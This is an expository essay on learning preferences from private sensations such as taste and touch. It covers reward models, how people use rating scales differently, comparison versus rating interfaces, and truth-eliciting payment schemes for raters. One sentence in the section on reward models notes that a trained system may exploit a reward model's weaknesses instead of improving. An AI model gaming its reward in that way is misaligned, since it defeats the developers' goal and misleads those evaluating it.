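# Preference learning from private sensations: taste, touch, pain and emotion

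## What a model can learn from a feeling it cannot check

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model uses people's choices or ratings to predict what they prefer. The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) presents it as an alternative to writing a system's goal by hand. Developers use it to train chat assistants, and researchers have begun to apply it to the senses, for instance to find the vibration that suits one person's hand. In this sensory work, a rater (anyone whose answers serve as training or test data) reports a private experience, something the rater senses or feels that no one else can observe directly.

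Suppose two people eat soup with bitter greens from the same pot, and one says it is too bitter while the other says it isn't. A food company trains a model on both answers, hoping to predict how much people will like the next recipe.

Two people can disagree about how a food tastes without either being careless or mistaken. *Phenome-wide investigation of dietary and health outcomes* reports that about a third of people find two compounds tasteless while others find them extremely bitter, and that three small variations in one receptor gene account for 50 to 80% of the differences in how much of these compounds people need before they notice them. The compounds are laboratory chemicals, but the gene also seems to affect how much people like real foods. *Genetic Variants Influencing Taste Perception and Food Preferences*, a review, cites a study in which people with two copies of the "taster"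 version liked rocket salad less than people with two copies of the "non-taster" version.

If the model's only input is the recipe, it is trained on two opposite answers to the same input. Let p be the predicted probability that an eater says "too bitter". Training looks for the p that makes the two recorded answers most probable together. Their joint probability is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. That is a sensible forecast for the next eater, but it is useless as a description of what either of the first two tasted, and asking them again a hundred times would not improve it.

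### Stimulus, experience, report, label

The stimulus is the soup, with a given amount of chicory and salt at a given temperature. The private experience is what each person tastes. The report is what each person says or chooses, and the label is what goes into the dataset. Everyday statements such as "the soup is bitter" don't distinguish between these four things, and neither do many descriptions of datasets.

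A laboratory can measure the stimulus and anyone can reread the report, but the experience between them is private. The link from stimulus to experience can vary, and so can the link from experience to report. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) notes that people differ in skin thickness and in the density of touch receptors, and that a buzz meant as a gentle notification may be too faint for an older user to feel and unpleasant for a younger one. It also notes that a person may rate a vibration 5 early in a session and 3 later, after feeling a wider range of them. The stimulus is the same and the report has changed, but it is hard to say whether the experience has changed too.

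How reports become labels deserves more attention. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models predict the taste of 215 plant-based foods, using more than 21,000 evaluations by human tasters. The tasters rated how similar each product was to the animal product it imitates. The benchmark averages those ratings for each product and pairs products of the same category, which gives 935 pairs. A model has to pick the product in each pair with the higher average. The label therefore amounts to "X is closer to the real thing than Y", even if no taster said that and some found Y far more convincing.

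It also matters who reports the feeling. A first-party label comes from the person who has the experience, as both soup labels do. A third-party label is an observer's guess at someone else's experience, and datasets of emotion in text typically consist of these. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds by having 123 social media users mark the emotions in 729 of their own posts and six other people then mark each post. Even a first-party label can differ from what the person felt, because the users were asked to select the emotions they believed the post expressed, and people sometimes write cheerful posts when they feel bad.

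### Feedback that others can check

In a programming task, by comparison, a model writes a program and a computer runs tests that pass or fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, calls this a verifiable reward and contrasts it with a learned reward, which developers use when no program can settle the matter, such as whether an answer is helpful. A checking program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, and anyone who doubts the score can run it again.

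The soup has no equivalent. A second taster can try it, but that adds a second report without testing the first. A chemist can measure the bitter compounds, but that checks only the stimulus. The company could serve the first eater the same soup next week under another name and see whether they complain again. That would be worth doing, since a model can't learn much from answers that change at random. But a consistent answer may come from a consistent sensation or from a habit of complaining.

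In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", such as when choosing the better of two poems. This doesn't quite fit sensations, because there may well be a right answer about how bitter a soup tasted to the person eating it, but only that person can give it.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) compare learning from automatic checkers with learning from human feedback as statistical problems. An automatic checker often gives a clean reward, but successes may be rare, so the main difficulty is finding them. With human feedback, the main difficulty is estimating the reward itself, because people are inconsistent and differ from one another. Automatic checkers usually capture only a narrow part of quality, so developers cannot rely on them alone.

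Developers face the same difficulty when they test what they have built. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers methods in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the goal. It notes that learning the goal as a separate step lets developers evaluate the result on its own. For sensations, that evaluation means checking how well the model predicts further reports. A model can predict them very well and still have learned mainly how people talk about their sensations.

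### From choices to scores, and from scores to products

Preference learning starts with people's reports, which are either ratings (this soup is a 4 out of 5) or comparisons (this soup over that one). Lambert says almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each option a single score, and use that score as a target.

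The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Its origin lies in chess: Zermelo published it in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) recounts. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater picks one option over the other:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

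Here r_A and r_B are the scores of options A and B. Suppose soup A scores 1.2 and soup B scores 0.1. The difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is about 0.75, so the model predicts that people will choose A about three times out of four. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.90.

Training works in the opposite direction, estimating the scores from the choices. If tasters pick A in 75 comparisons out of 100, the scores that make those choices most probable differ by the natural logarithm of 75/25, which is again about 1.1. With many soups, the model computes each score from features of the soup, such as its ingredients, so it can also score soups that nobody has tasted. This procedure is logistic regression on differences in reward.

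A reward model trained on comparisons predicts choices only from the difference between two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.1 predict the same choices as 1.2 and 0.1, so comparisons alone cannot set a zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Its scores can't show whether two soups were both delicious or both revolting. This is a serious gap for pain, where it matters a great deal whether the better of two treatments is bearable.

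The score difference also doesn't show who chose what. Those 75 wins could come from a hundred people who all lean mildly towards A, or from 75 people who strongly dislike B and 25 who strongly dislike A. The difference is 1.1 in both cases, unless the model has information about the person choosing.

The simplest way to get a high-scoring candidate is to generate several, score them all and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N sampling. The alternative is to train the system that generates the candidates to produce high-scoring ones more often. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained system close to its starting point because, as Liu and colleagues explain, it may otherwise exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

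Zhang and colleagues ran the whole sequence separately for each of 13 participants, who held a game controller and felt pairs of three-second vibrations. The vibrations differed in strength, in the balance between the controller's two motors, and in the rate and length of the pulses. After each of 40 pairs, the participant picked one and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The system fitted a score over all possible settings using a formula closely related to Bradley–Terry, gave unsure choices less weight, and used the current estimate to select the most informative next pair. At the end, it recommended the setting with the highest estimated score. Thomas and colleagues envision a similar system for food that would propose and refine recipes and perhaps guide robotic chefs, but its scores would represent a panel's average rather than one person's preferences.

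### How strong, which kind, how much liked

Someone who says "too bitter" is reporting what kind of taste it is, that there is a lot of it, and that they object to it. Sensory researchers measure these separately. In *Sensitivity to Sweet and Salty Tastes in Children and Adolescents*, participants first named the taste (sweet, salty, sour, bitter, umami or none), then marked its strength on a line from 0 to 10, and finally its pleasantness on a line from −5 to +5.

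The second eater's "no" could therefore mean that they tasted no bitterness, tasted it only faintly, or tasted it as strongly as the first eater did but liked it, as many coffee drinkers do. The dataset records the same "no" in each case. A cook would want to know which, since masking the bitterness would please the first eater but spoil the soup for someone who enjoys it.

People who find a taste equally strong can differ in how much they like it. In *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards*, Davidovich, Shestakova and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate five sugar solutions for sweetness, from 0 to 200, and for liking, from −100 to +100. They classed the 28 people who liked the strongest solution best as sweet-likers and the other 72 as sweet-dislikers. The two groups gave that solution nearly the same average sweetness rating, 159 for likers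 and 162 for dislikers, but their average liking was +51 and −16. The difference in liking was expected because the researchers had grouped people by liking, so the finding is the similar sweetness ratings. *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes* reports that most earlier studies agree, although in some of them, and in the paper's own experiment, dislikers reported stronger sweetness. *Sweet Taste as a Predictor of Dietary Intake*, a systematic review, found that liking ratings tracked what people eat better than strength ratings did, though not consistently.

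When people are asked what kind of sensation they have, their answers depend on vocabulary. *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features* (Li, Panwar and colleagues, 2017) used ratings of 476 odorous molecules by 49 untrained people, who scored each smell for strength, for pleasantness and on 19 descriptive words. For one molecule, cyclopentanethiol, 16 people did not apply the word "garlic" at all and 9 gave it the full 100. Relative to their averages, ratings on the words varied much more from person to person than ratings of strength or pleasantness. Some of that may be arithmetic, since a word that seldom applies has a low average, which makes any spread look large by comparison. But the words themselves are also a problem. *Olfactory perception of chemically diverse molecules* reports that people's use of a descriptor depends strongly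 on how familiar the smell is, and that "spices" can call up many different smells while "garlic" is fairly specific. The split over cyclopentanethiol is more striking because "garlic" ought to be one of the easier words.

How informative an average is also depends on the question asked. With the two groups weighted by size, the strongest sugar solution has an average sweetness of 161, which describes both groups fairly well, but an average liking of about +2, which describes neither. A developer who wanted the highest average liking would choose the middle solution, at about +14, narrowly ahead of the next stronger one. The middle solution is also the dislikers' favorite, but the likers give it an average of only +12, compared with +51 for their own favorite.

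Sugar water is an easy case because the stimulus is known and there is a clear split between two groups. Food, touch, pain and emotion are seldom that simple, and all of them raise three questions. What do people's reports of a private experience reflect besides the experience itself? What, if anything, does the average of many reports measure? And what does a system produce when its developers optimize it for that average?

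## How a sensation becomes a number or a choice

A rating depends on what a person felt and also on how that person turns feelings into numbers. Call the two soup eaters Ana and Ben, and suppose the food company asks each of them to rate the bitterness from 0 to 100. In symbols, a rating is

y = g_i(s_i(x))

where x is the soup, s_i(x) is the sensation it gives person i, and g_i is that person's scale use, meaning their habits in turning a sensation into a number.

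A hypothetical machine measures how bitter a soup tastes to each person and gives 60 for Ana and 40 for Ben. Ben reports his sensation as it is, so he answers 40. Ana is wary of high numbers and always answers 10 plus half her sensation, so she also answers 40. The dataset shows them agreeing, though the soup is one and a half times as bitter to Ana. If the cook adds chicory to Ben's bowl until his sensation also reaches 60, he answers 60 and Ana still answers 40, so the dataset shows a difference even though both now taste the same bitterness.

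No such machine exists, and ratings show only g_i and s_i combined. If all Ana's sensations were half as strong and her answer were 10 plus the whole sensation, she would give the same ratings as before, so more ratings of soup could not show which description of her is right. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists this among the standing doubts about survey scales, since a "6 out of 10" may not mean the same to two people, or to one person a year later.

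Researchers can estimate scale use from questions that should have the same answer for everyone. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, had 3,358 online workers use a 0–100 slider to rate things like the darkness of a circle and the curviness of a line, as well as 33 aspects of their own lives. People who gave higher numbers to the pictures tended to give higher numbers to their lives, though the correlation was only 0.12. Apart from random error, one person's answers to the shared questions were close to a straight-line function of another's, so two numbers describe a person's scale use fairly well, one for how far they shift their answers up or down and one for how widely they spread them. Nearly 90% of the variation in spread persisted when people answered again, typically seven weeks later, compared with about half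 of the variation in shift.

### Rating scales and what they take for granted

A category scale offers a few ordered answers, such as 1 to 5. Averaging those answers treats the steps between them as equal. Suppose soup A gets two 4s and soup B gets a 2 and a 5, so that A wins by 4 to 3.5. If the step from 4 to 5 covers a much larger change in sensation than the others, so that a 5 should count as 10, B wins by 6 to 4. Some methodologists forbid such averages. Larroulet Philippi argues that the ban is too strict, because these averages can sometimes support a claim that one group is higher than another.

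A visual analogue scale is a line with words only at its ends, such as "no pain" and "worst pain you have ever experienced", on which the person marks a point. It avoids coarse steps, but anyone who uses it to compare people assumes that the ends mean the same thing to each person. Linda Bartoshuk, who studies taste, challenged that assumption in an exchange with Norwick, Choi and Ben-Shachar in *On Self Reports*. Her example compared women who have all given birth with men who have never had kidney stones or similarly painful conditions. The worst pain they remember probably differs, on average, between the two groups, so a mark halfway along the line probably represents a different amount of pain in each.

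The general labelled magnitude scale puts more words along the line, at uneven distances, and ends at the "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind". In the version that Webb, Bolhuis and colleagues (2015) used in *The Relationships Between Common Measurements of Taste Function*, "weak" is at 6 out of 100, "moderate" at 17, "strong" at 35 and "very strong" at 52, but people see only the words. Because the top of the scale can be a sensation other than taste, there is room for people whose tastes are unusually intense. Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues (2004), in *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales*, describe the relative spacing of such words as essentially constant, while the intensities they stand for depend on what is being rated. For example, a weak migraine is far more intense than a weak smell of roses.

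Even on this scale, ratings of one quinine solution ran from 8.7 to 90.0 in a test cited by the review *One of the major challenges of masking the bitter taste in medications*. It's impossible to tell from the ratings alone how much of that range reflects taste and how much reflects how people use the scale. A version for liking runs from the strongest imaginable disliking to the strongest imaginable liking. *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale with the Hedonic 9-Point Scale* reports that this version and the 9-point scale, with 200 people on each, were similarly good at detecting differences within a person. The more extreme endpoints are meant for comparing groups, and they help only if people's most extreme pleasures and dislikes are unrelated to food.

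A 40 on a magnitude scale may not mean a sensation twice as strong as a 20, though users of these scales often read it that way. In Birnbaum (1980), data from nine experiments favored the theory that people judge the difference between two sensations even when asked for their ratio.

### Supertasters

The best-known case in which the way people use a rating scale hides a difference in sensation involves PROP, a bitter laboratory chemical that some people cannot taste. Bartoshuk divides people into nontasters, medium tasters and supertasters of PROP. She reports that supertasters also get the strongest sensations from other tastes, chili and the feel of fat, and she links this to the number of fungiform papillae, the small bumps on the tongue that contain taste buds.

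Ordinary labelled scales can conceal all this, because people judge "very strong" by their own experience. Bartoshuk compares such a scale to a ruler printed on elastic, which each person stretches to fit the sensations they know. Suppose a "very strong" taste is 80 units of sensation for supertasters and 50 for nontasters, and that everyone rates stimuli as a percentage of their own "very strong". With invented numbers, three stimuli could come out like this:

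| Stimulus | Supertasters' sensation | Nontasters' sensation | Supertasters' rating | Nontasters' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very bitter solution | 80 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Sweet solution | 56 | 35 | 70 | 70 |
| Burn away from the tongue | 40 | 40 | 50 | 80 |

The ratings understate the large difference and don't show the moderate one at all. The burn feels the same to both groups, but the ratings make nontasters look more sensitive to it. Bartoshuk calls this error a reversal artifact.

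Her remedy was cross-modality matching, in which people judge one sense against another. In the form called magnitude matching, they rate tastes and the loudness of tones on a single scale. If Ana's scale use multiplies every sensation by some number k, her taste rating divided by her tone rating is

k·s(taste) / k·s(tone) = s(taste) / s(tone)

and k cancels out. When Bartoshuk's team asked people to rate tones, tastes and the words themselves in this way, supertasters matched a "very strong" taste to a louder sound than nontasters did. The same words stood for stronger sensations in one group than in the other.

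The method requires only that hearing be unrelated to tasting, so that the tone is equally loud on average in each group. The tone doesn't have to be equally loud to everyone, which nobody could verify. The method is much better for comparing groups than for correcting Ana's ratings, since her hearing may be unusual.

Norwick and colleagues objected that psychologists already had adequate safeguards in random assignment, which spreads different kinds of raters evenly over the conditions of an experiment, and repeated measurement, which compares each person only with themselves. They also pointed out that Bartoshuk's alternatives were flawed too, since she had conceded that a standard everyone perceives identically will probably never be found. Bartoshuk agreed about the safeguards, but nobody can assign people at random to be supertasters. The same limit applies to preference data, so a developer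 can safely compare Ana's ratings of two soups but not Ana's rating with Ben's.

A more serious problem for matching is that the standard may not be independent. Webb and colleagues had 65 women rate the heaviness of six jars and the intensity of several tastes. Those who rated PROP as more bitter also rated the jars as heavier, with a correlation of 0.46, and *A Comparison of Psychophysical Dose-Response Behaviour across 16 Sweeteners* reports a similar correlation of 0.472 between sweetness and heaviness ratings. Both teams attributed this to differences in how people use the scale and corrected for it. The sweetener team divided the group's average heaviness rating by each person's average, then multiplied that person's sweetness ratings by the result. If the group averages 20 and Ana averages 30, her sweetness rating of 45 becomes 30.

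But Ana might feel both weight and sweetness more strongly than other people do. That would produce the same correlation, and the correction would remove a real difference. Multiplying the ratings also wouldn't remove a constant shift like Ana's extra 10 points, and Benjamin and colleagues found that people do shift their answers. Using tones has another problem, because hearing and taste may not be fully independent. Webb and colleagues note that middle-ear infections can damage the taste nerves, and these infections can also impair hearing.

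Standards closer to taste are riskier still. *First objective evaluation of taste sensitivity to 6-n-propylthiouracil (PROP)* describes a test that classifies people by whether PROP tastes stronger to them than salt does. The test assumes that salt tastes equally strong to all PROP groups, but Webb and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.26 between how strong people find salt and how strong they find PROP.

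Bartoshuk proposed checking scales against anatomy. On a valid scale, people with more papillae should rate PROP as more bitter. Webb and colleagues found no such link (correlation −0.08), even though they used the general scale. They hadn't asked about past nerve damage, which can dull taste without changing the papillae, but several other studies have also found no link between papillae and taste. The problem may therefore lie with the check rather than the scale.

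### Drift, context and anchoring

Scale use also changes within a person. Bartoshuk cites an experiment by Birnbaum in which separate groups rated the size of a number on a 10-point scale. The number 9 got an average rating of 5.13, and 221 got 3.10. Presumably 9 seemed large because people compared it with other single digits, and 221 seemed small because they compared it with other numbers in the hundreds.

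Range-frequency theory, developed in the 1960s to explain such effects, holds that a rating depends on the range of the stimuli and on how often each level occurs. The range alone can reproduce the drift from 5 to 3 that Zhang and colleagues describe for vibrations. Suppose a vibration produces a sensation of 50, and the sensations so far have run from 30 to 60. The 50 is two thirds of the way up that range, which is a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. If a later vibration produces a 90, the same 50 is only one third of the way up the wider range and is rated 3. Presenting the stimuli in a different random order to each person spreads this effect evenly over the stimuli, but each person's ratings still contain it.

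Anchoring is a related effect in which an early example or number pulls later judgments towards it. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, name it as one reason users' opinions change over time.

Survey researchers use anchors to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) reports that Kerala has the highest life expectancy of any Indian state and also the highest rate of self-reported illness. In the paper's method, anchoring vignettes, people rate themselves and then several invented characters on the same scale. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their say in government as 3 out of 5. Ana gives a 2 to a woman who is petitioning for clean water, and Ben gives her a 4. Ana has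 placed herself above the woman and Ben has placed himself below her, so their equal ratings hide a difference in how much say they think they have.

The correction depends on two assumptions. Each person must use the scale the same way when rating themselves as when rating the characters (response consistency), and everyone must understand a character's situation the same way, apart from random error (vignette equivalence). Critics such as the economist Angus Deaton doubt the second assumption, because people may fill in missing details from their own lives.

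For sensations, the second assumption is even harder to meet. A written vignette has to describe a soup with words like "moderately bitter", whose meaning is in question, and a real sample of bitter soup will taste different to different people. Pictures and weights avoid some of these problems, but they measure how a person uses numbers in general, and that person may use them differently when rating bitterness. Benjamin and colleagues also found that with a realistic number of calibration questions, corrected scores for individuals are biased and noisy, so they correct group statistics such as averages and variances instead.

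### Choosing instead of rating

A comparison doesn't require a number. If Ana likes soup A more than soup B, any way of using the scale that gives higher numbers to stronger liking will preserve that order. Her rule of 10 plus half changes both ratings but not which is larger. When she picks one soup instead of rating both, her choice doesn't depend on g_i or any slow drift in it, because she judges both soups at nearly the same time. Changes in the sensation itself can still affect her choice, for example if the first soup dulls her tongue.

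Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested how much this helps by having experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 when built from comparisons and 0.697 when built from ratings. The advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. Ties in the ratings may explain part of it, since five possible scores cannot put 50 paintings in a full order.

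Comparisons lose information too. Ana may love A and hate B while Ben finds A only slightly better, but the dataset records both choices as "A over B". Repeated choices recover some information about the strength of a preference, since more consistent choices produce a larger score difference. But consistency also depends on how well a person can tell the options apart. An attentive taster with a mild preference may choose A as reliably as a distracted one who loves it. And if someone picks A every time, no finite score difference fits best.

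Choices don't give us a common unit for comparing how strongly people feel either. If all Ana's likes and dislikes were twice as strong, she would still pick the same soups, so we can't tell from her choices whether she feels more strongly than Ben does.

Zhang and colleagues gave less weight to choices people were unsure of, which partly fixes the problem. But a confidence score is itself a rating, and people use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 5. Confidence also differs from strength of preference, because Ana can be certain that she likes A only a little more.

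Another option is to collect both ratings and comparisons. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, note that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people, but a few ratings quickly separate good items from bad ones. Comparisons are better for ordering the good items, but starting with them wastes effort, because 50 soups make 1,225 pairs, many of them between bad soups. Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods by taking the order from comparisons and setting the scale with paintings that different experts had rated similarly. The resulting scores have a meaning that these experts share, but other people may not.

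### Six ways of asking

Ou and colleagues tested how the form of the question affects a system that learns from the answers. They wrote the paper in 2022 and published it in October 2026. In their online experiment, 360 people guided a program that either summarized news articles or adjusted the colors of photos, with 30 people for each combination of task and interface. The six interfaces were:

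- a slider for one result at a time
- a choice between two results, with ties allowed
- a slider for each of several results
- a ranking of several results without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a hybrid, in which people ranked results by placing them on a labelled scale, so that they could also show how far apart the results were

Each person worked on three articles or photos. The program showed near-random settings for four rounds, then used the person's answers to propose new ones until the person was satisfied or had completed 20 rounds.

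In both tasks, people who used a single slider took more rounds than those who chose between two results or used several sliders. Some of that is expected because they saw only one result per round, but they also spent longer on each result. Ou and colleagues recommend the hybrid as the best way to collect informative feedback, and the choice between two results when speed matters most.

In the paper's figures, the hybrid scored significantly higher than all five alternatives for photos. For summaries, it clearly beat only the single slider and scored significantly lower than the choice between two results, although the paper's text describes it as the winner in both tasks.

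The scores are hard to compare because users gave the slider scores themselves, while the program inferred scores from choices and plain rankings. A higher score may therefore come from the scoring method rather than from a better photo. Everyone also rated their final satisfaction on the same 100-point scale, which is a fairer test. For photos, satisfaction with the hybrid did not differ significantly from satisfaction with the two-result choice, the several sliders or the plain rankings. For summaries, the hybrid beat only the several sliders, by about 9 points.

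A person ranking several soups has to taste them one after another and remember the first while tasting the last, whereas photos can be ranked side by side on a screen. For taste, asking people to choose between two samples may therefore be more practical, even where a ranking would yield more information.

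## Rewarding honest reports that cannot be verified

All these ways of asking work only if people taste attentively and answer honestly. The food company would pay extra for that, but it can't check the answers. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) points out that anyone who already knew each person's true answer wouldn't need a survey. The company can, however, compare people's answers with each other and base their pay on the comparison. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 schemes for doing this.

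### Random answers, guesses and exaggeration

With a flat fee, a rater who clicks at random earns as much as one who tastes carefully, and finishes sooner. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) mentions that the news site Slashdot gave users points for rating comments, and its staff saw ratings arrive faster than anyone could have read the comments. Random answers weaken a measured preference without reversing it. If careful tasters pick soup A 75% of the time but a fifth of all answers are random, raters overall pick it only 70% of the time, and the difference in Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 1.1 to 0.85.

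Rewarding people when their answers match is an obvious way to encourage honesty, but it can give them a reason to misreport. Von Ahn and Dabbish used such rewards in a 2004 game in which two players labelled the same image and scored if their labels agreed. Lehmann objects that this rewards guessing what the other player will write: a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", since the other player probably will. Likewise, if Ana finds a soup too bitter but expects 70% of tasters to call it fine, she can expect to earn more by calling it fine. Hiring more tasters doesn't help, because everyone who shares her opinion has the same reason to hide it.

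Exaggeration becomes a problem when raters care about the result, perhaps because they will eat the soup. Suppose five tasters each state how much chicory they would like, from 0 to 100, and the company uses the average. Ana wants 20 and the other four say 50. If she answers honestly, the average is 44, but if she answers 0, it is 40, which she prefers. If everyone reasons this way, most answers end up at 0 or 100, and the average mostly reflects how many people want more chicory rather than how much they want.

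The company could instead use the median, the middle answer. If tasters only want the amount to be close to their own favorite, nobody gains by exaggerating. Ana can move the median only by giving an answer on the other side of it, which moves it away from her favorite.

There is no such fix for choices in general. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, every rule for picking a winner either lets one voter always decide or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training reward models on many people's comparisons as an implicit vote, often equivalent to the Borda count, and lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

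### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues proposed paying raters according to how well their reports help predict someone else's report. Their example is a product of uncertain quality, but the same numbers can be applied to soup. Half of all batches are strong and half are mild. A strong batch is too bitter for 85% of people, and a mild batch is too bitter for 45%. Ben tastes soup from one batch and doesn't find it too bitter.

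1. Ben reports either "fine" or "too bitter".
2. The company uses his report to update its estimate of whether the batch is strong, and then forecasts what another taster of that batch, the reference rater, will say. After "fine", it forecasts a 54% chance of "too bitter". After "too bitter", it forecasts 71%.
3. The reference rater reports.
4. The company scores Ben by the logarithm of the probability that its forecast gave to the reference rater's actual answer.

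Since Ben did find the soup fine, 54% is also the right forecast from his point of view. His expected scores are

honest report: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

false report: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

so honesty pays better. A payment for matching would have favored the lie, because the other taster is slightly more likely to say "too bitter". The company can add a constant so that nobody owes money, and it can multiply all scores to make careful tasting worth the effort. A large enough multiplier also outweighs a rater's personal interest in the result, if the company knows roughly how large that interest is.

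However, honesty is Ben's best choice only if he expects the reference rater to be honest. If everyone calls every batch "too bitter", each person scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34. That is better than anyone can expect from honest reporting, and nobody gains by being the only one to stop. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the reference raters at random after the reports are in, and funding each rater's reward from the others' payments so that the group as a whole can't profit from colluding.

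### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the company to know how common strong batches are and how people react to them. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, gets this background from the raters. Each taster answers two questions: whether the soup is too bitter for them, and what percentage of tasters will say that it is. An answer earns a high score if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted:

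information score of answer k = ln(x_k / y_k)

Here x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, and y_k is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. The full formula adds a score for the person's own predictions, p_j for each answer j:

total score = ln(x_k / y_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

The added part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight.

Suppose 30 of 100 tasters find the soup too bitter and predict that 40% of people will agree. The other 70 find it fine and predict that only 15% will find it too bitter.

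| Answer | Share who gave it | Geometric mean of predictions | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too bitter | 30% | 20.1% | +0.40 |
| Fine | 70% | 76.6% | −0.09 |

The minority answer wins because people underestimated how common it would be. Ben, who honestly found the soup fine, still had good reason to say so, because he didn't know the result when he answered. He predicted that 85% of people would find it fine, and he could expect those who disagreed to predict a lower percentage. He therefore expected the group's average prediction to be too low, which would make "fine" surprisingly common. By the same reasoning, Ana expected "too bitter" to be surprisingly common. Weaver and Prelec compare this to an exam, where two students with different answers can't both be right but each does best to write down what they believe.

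The proof assumes a crowd so large that no single answer changes the totals, and few tasting panels are that large. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, though, the scores discriminated well with samples of about ten, and later variants need only three people. A harder restriction for sensory work is that the method needs answers in categories, so a company using a 0–100 rating must divide the scale into a few bands.

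### When Ana's taste is no guide to Ben's

Both mechanisms rely on each person's experience being evidence about other people's. Suppose that a strong batch is too bitter for 70% of people and a mild one for 60%, instead of 85% and 45%. The overall share is still 65%, but the company now forecasts 64.3% after Ben says "fine" and 65.4% after he says "too bitter". The lie used to lower his score by an average of 0.069 points and now lowers it by 0.00027, about 260 times less (calculated before rounding the forecasts). If a point is worth a dollar, honesty earns him less than three hundredths of a cent more than lying. The company could restore the original incentive by multiplying the payments by 260, but then Ben's pay for a single answer would vary by more than $150 depending on what the reference rater says.

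For some sensations the incentive may vanish. If Ana knows that about a third of people can't taste certain bitter compounds, tasting one tells her about her own genes but not whether the next person can taste it. Whether or not she tastes it, she predicts that a third of people will say they can't, and so does everyone else who knows the figure. Both answers are then about as common as predicted and score about ln 1 = 0, so lying doesn't lower her score. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) gives the general reason, which is that the truth serum in effect rewards people for the information their answers carry about everyone else's, beyond what a random peer's answer provides. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that in peer prediction, when a rater's experience has no link to the statistic used for scoring, giving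 the same answer every time scores at least as well as honesty. The incentive is thus weakest where tastes are most individual, which is also where a company that wants to learn one person's taste most needs honest answers.

Admittedly, people's behavior depends on what they believe about others. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which students willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many others would. If Ana overestimates how typical she is, she will expect honesty to be rewarded even when it isn't. She may lose that belief after repeated feedback.

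The mechanisms also assume a common prior: before tasting, everyone has the same beliefs about the batches and about how people react to them. Weaver and Prelec concede that in practice even people who give the same answer make quite different predictions. Taste adds a further problem because people know things about themselves. If Ana knows she is unusually sensitive, a soup she finds slightly too bitter is probably mild. A company that doesn't know this will draw the wrong conclusion from her honest answer, and she may earn more by saying "fine".

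Miller and colleagues would have the company sort raters into types using their past ratings, so that it gives Ana's complaints the right weight. They also suggest asking people for their prior beliefs before they taste. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) still assumes a common prior but lets people with the same experience end up with different beliefs, within limits on how the experience may shift those beliefs.

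Goel and Faltings (2020) have the most relevant reply for private tastes. Their mechanism, as Lehmann describes it, uses correlations between several answers from each person, so in theory it works even for traits such as height. Ana's reaction to a bitter compound may not predict Ben's, but it can help predict her own reaction to rocket salad. Other people who react to the compound as she does should also react similarly to rocket salad. If she lies about the compound, the company compares her with the wrong people, and her other answers predict theirs less well. This seems promising for taste, although a shared habit of complaining could produce the same correlations.

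### Experiments with people

*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. According to Lehmann, players repeatedly received one of two signals and reported it, and could see what each combination of reports would pay. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth, while a group on fixed pay reported more truthfully. The conditions favored fixed pay, since reading the signal took no effort and the many rounds made coordination easy.

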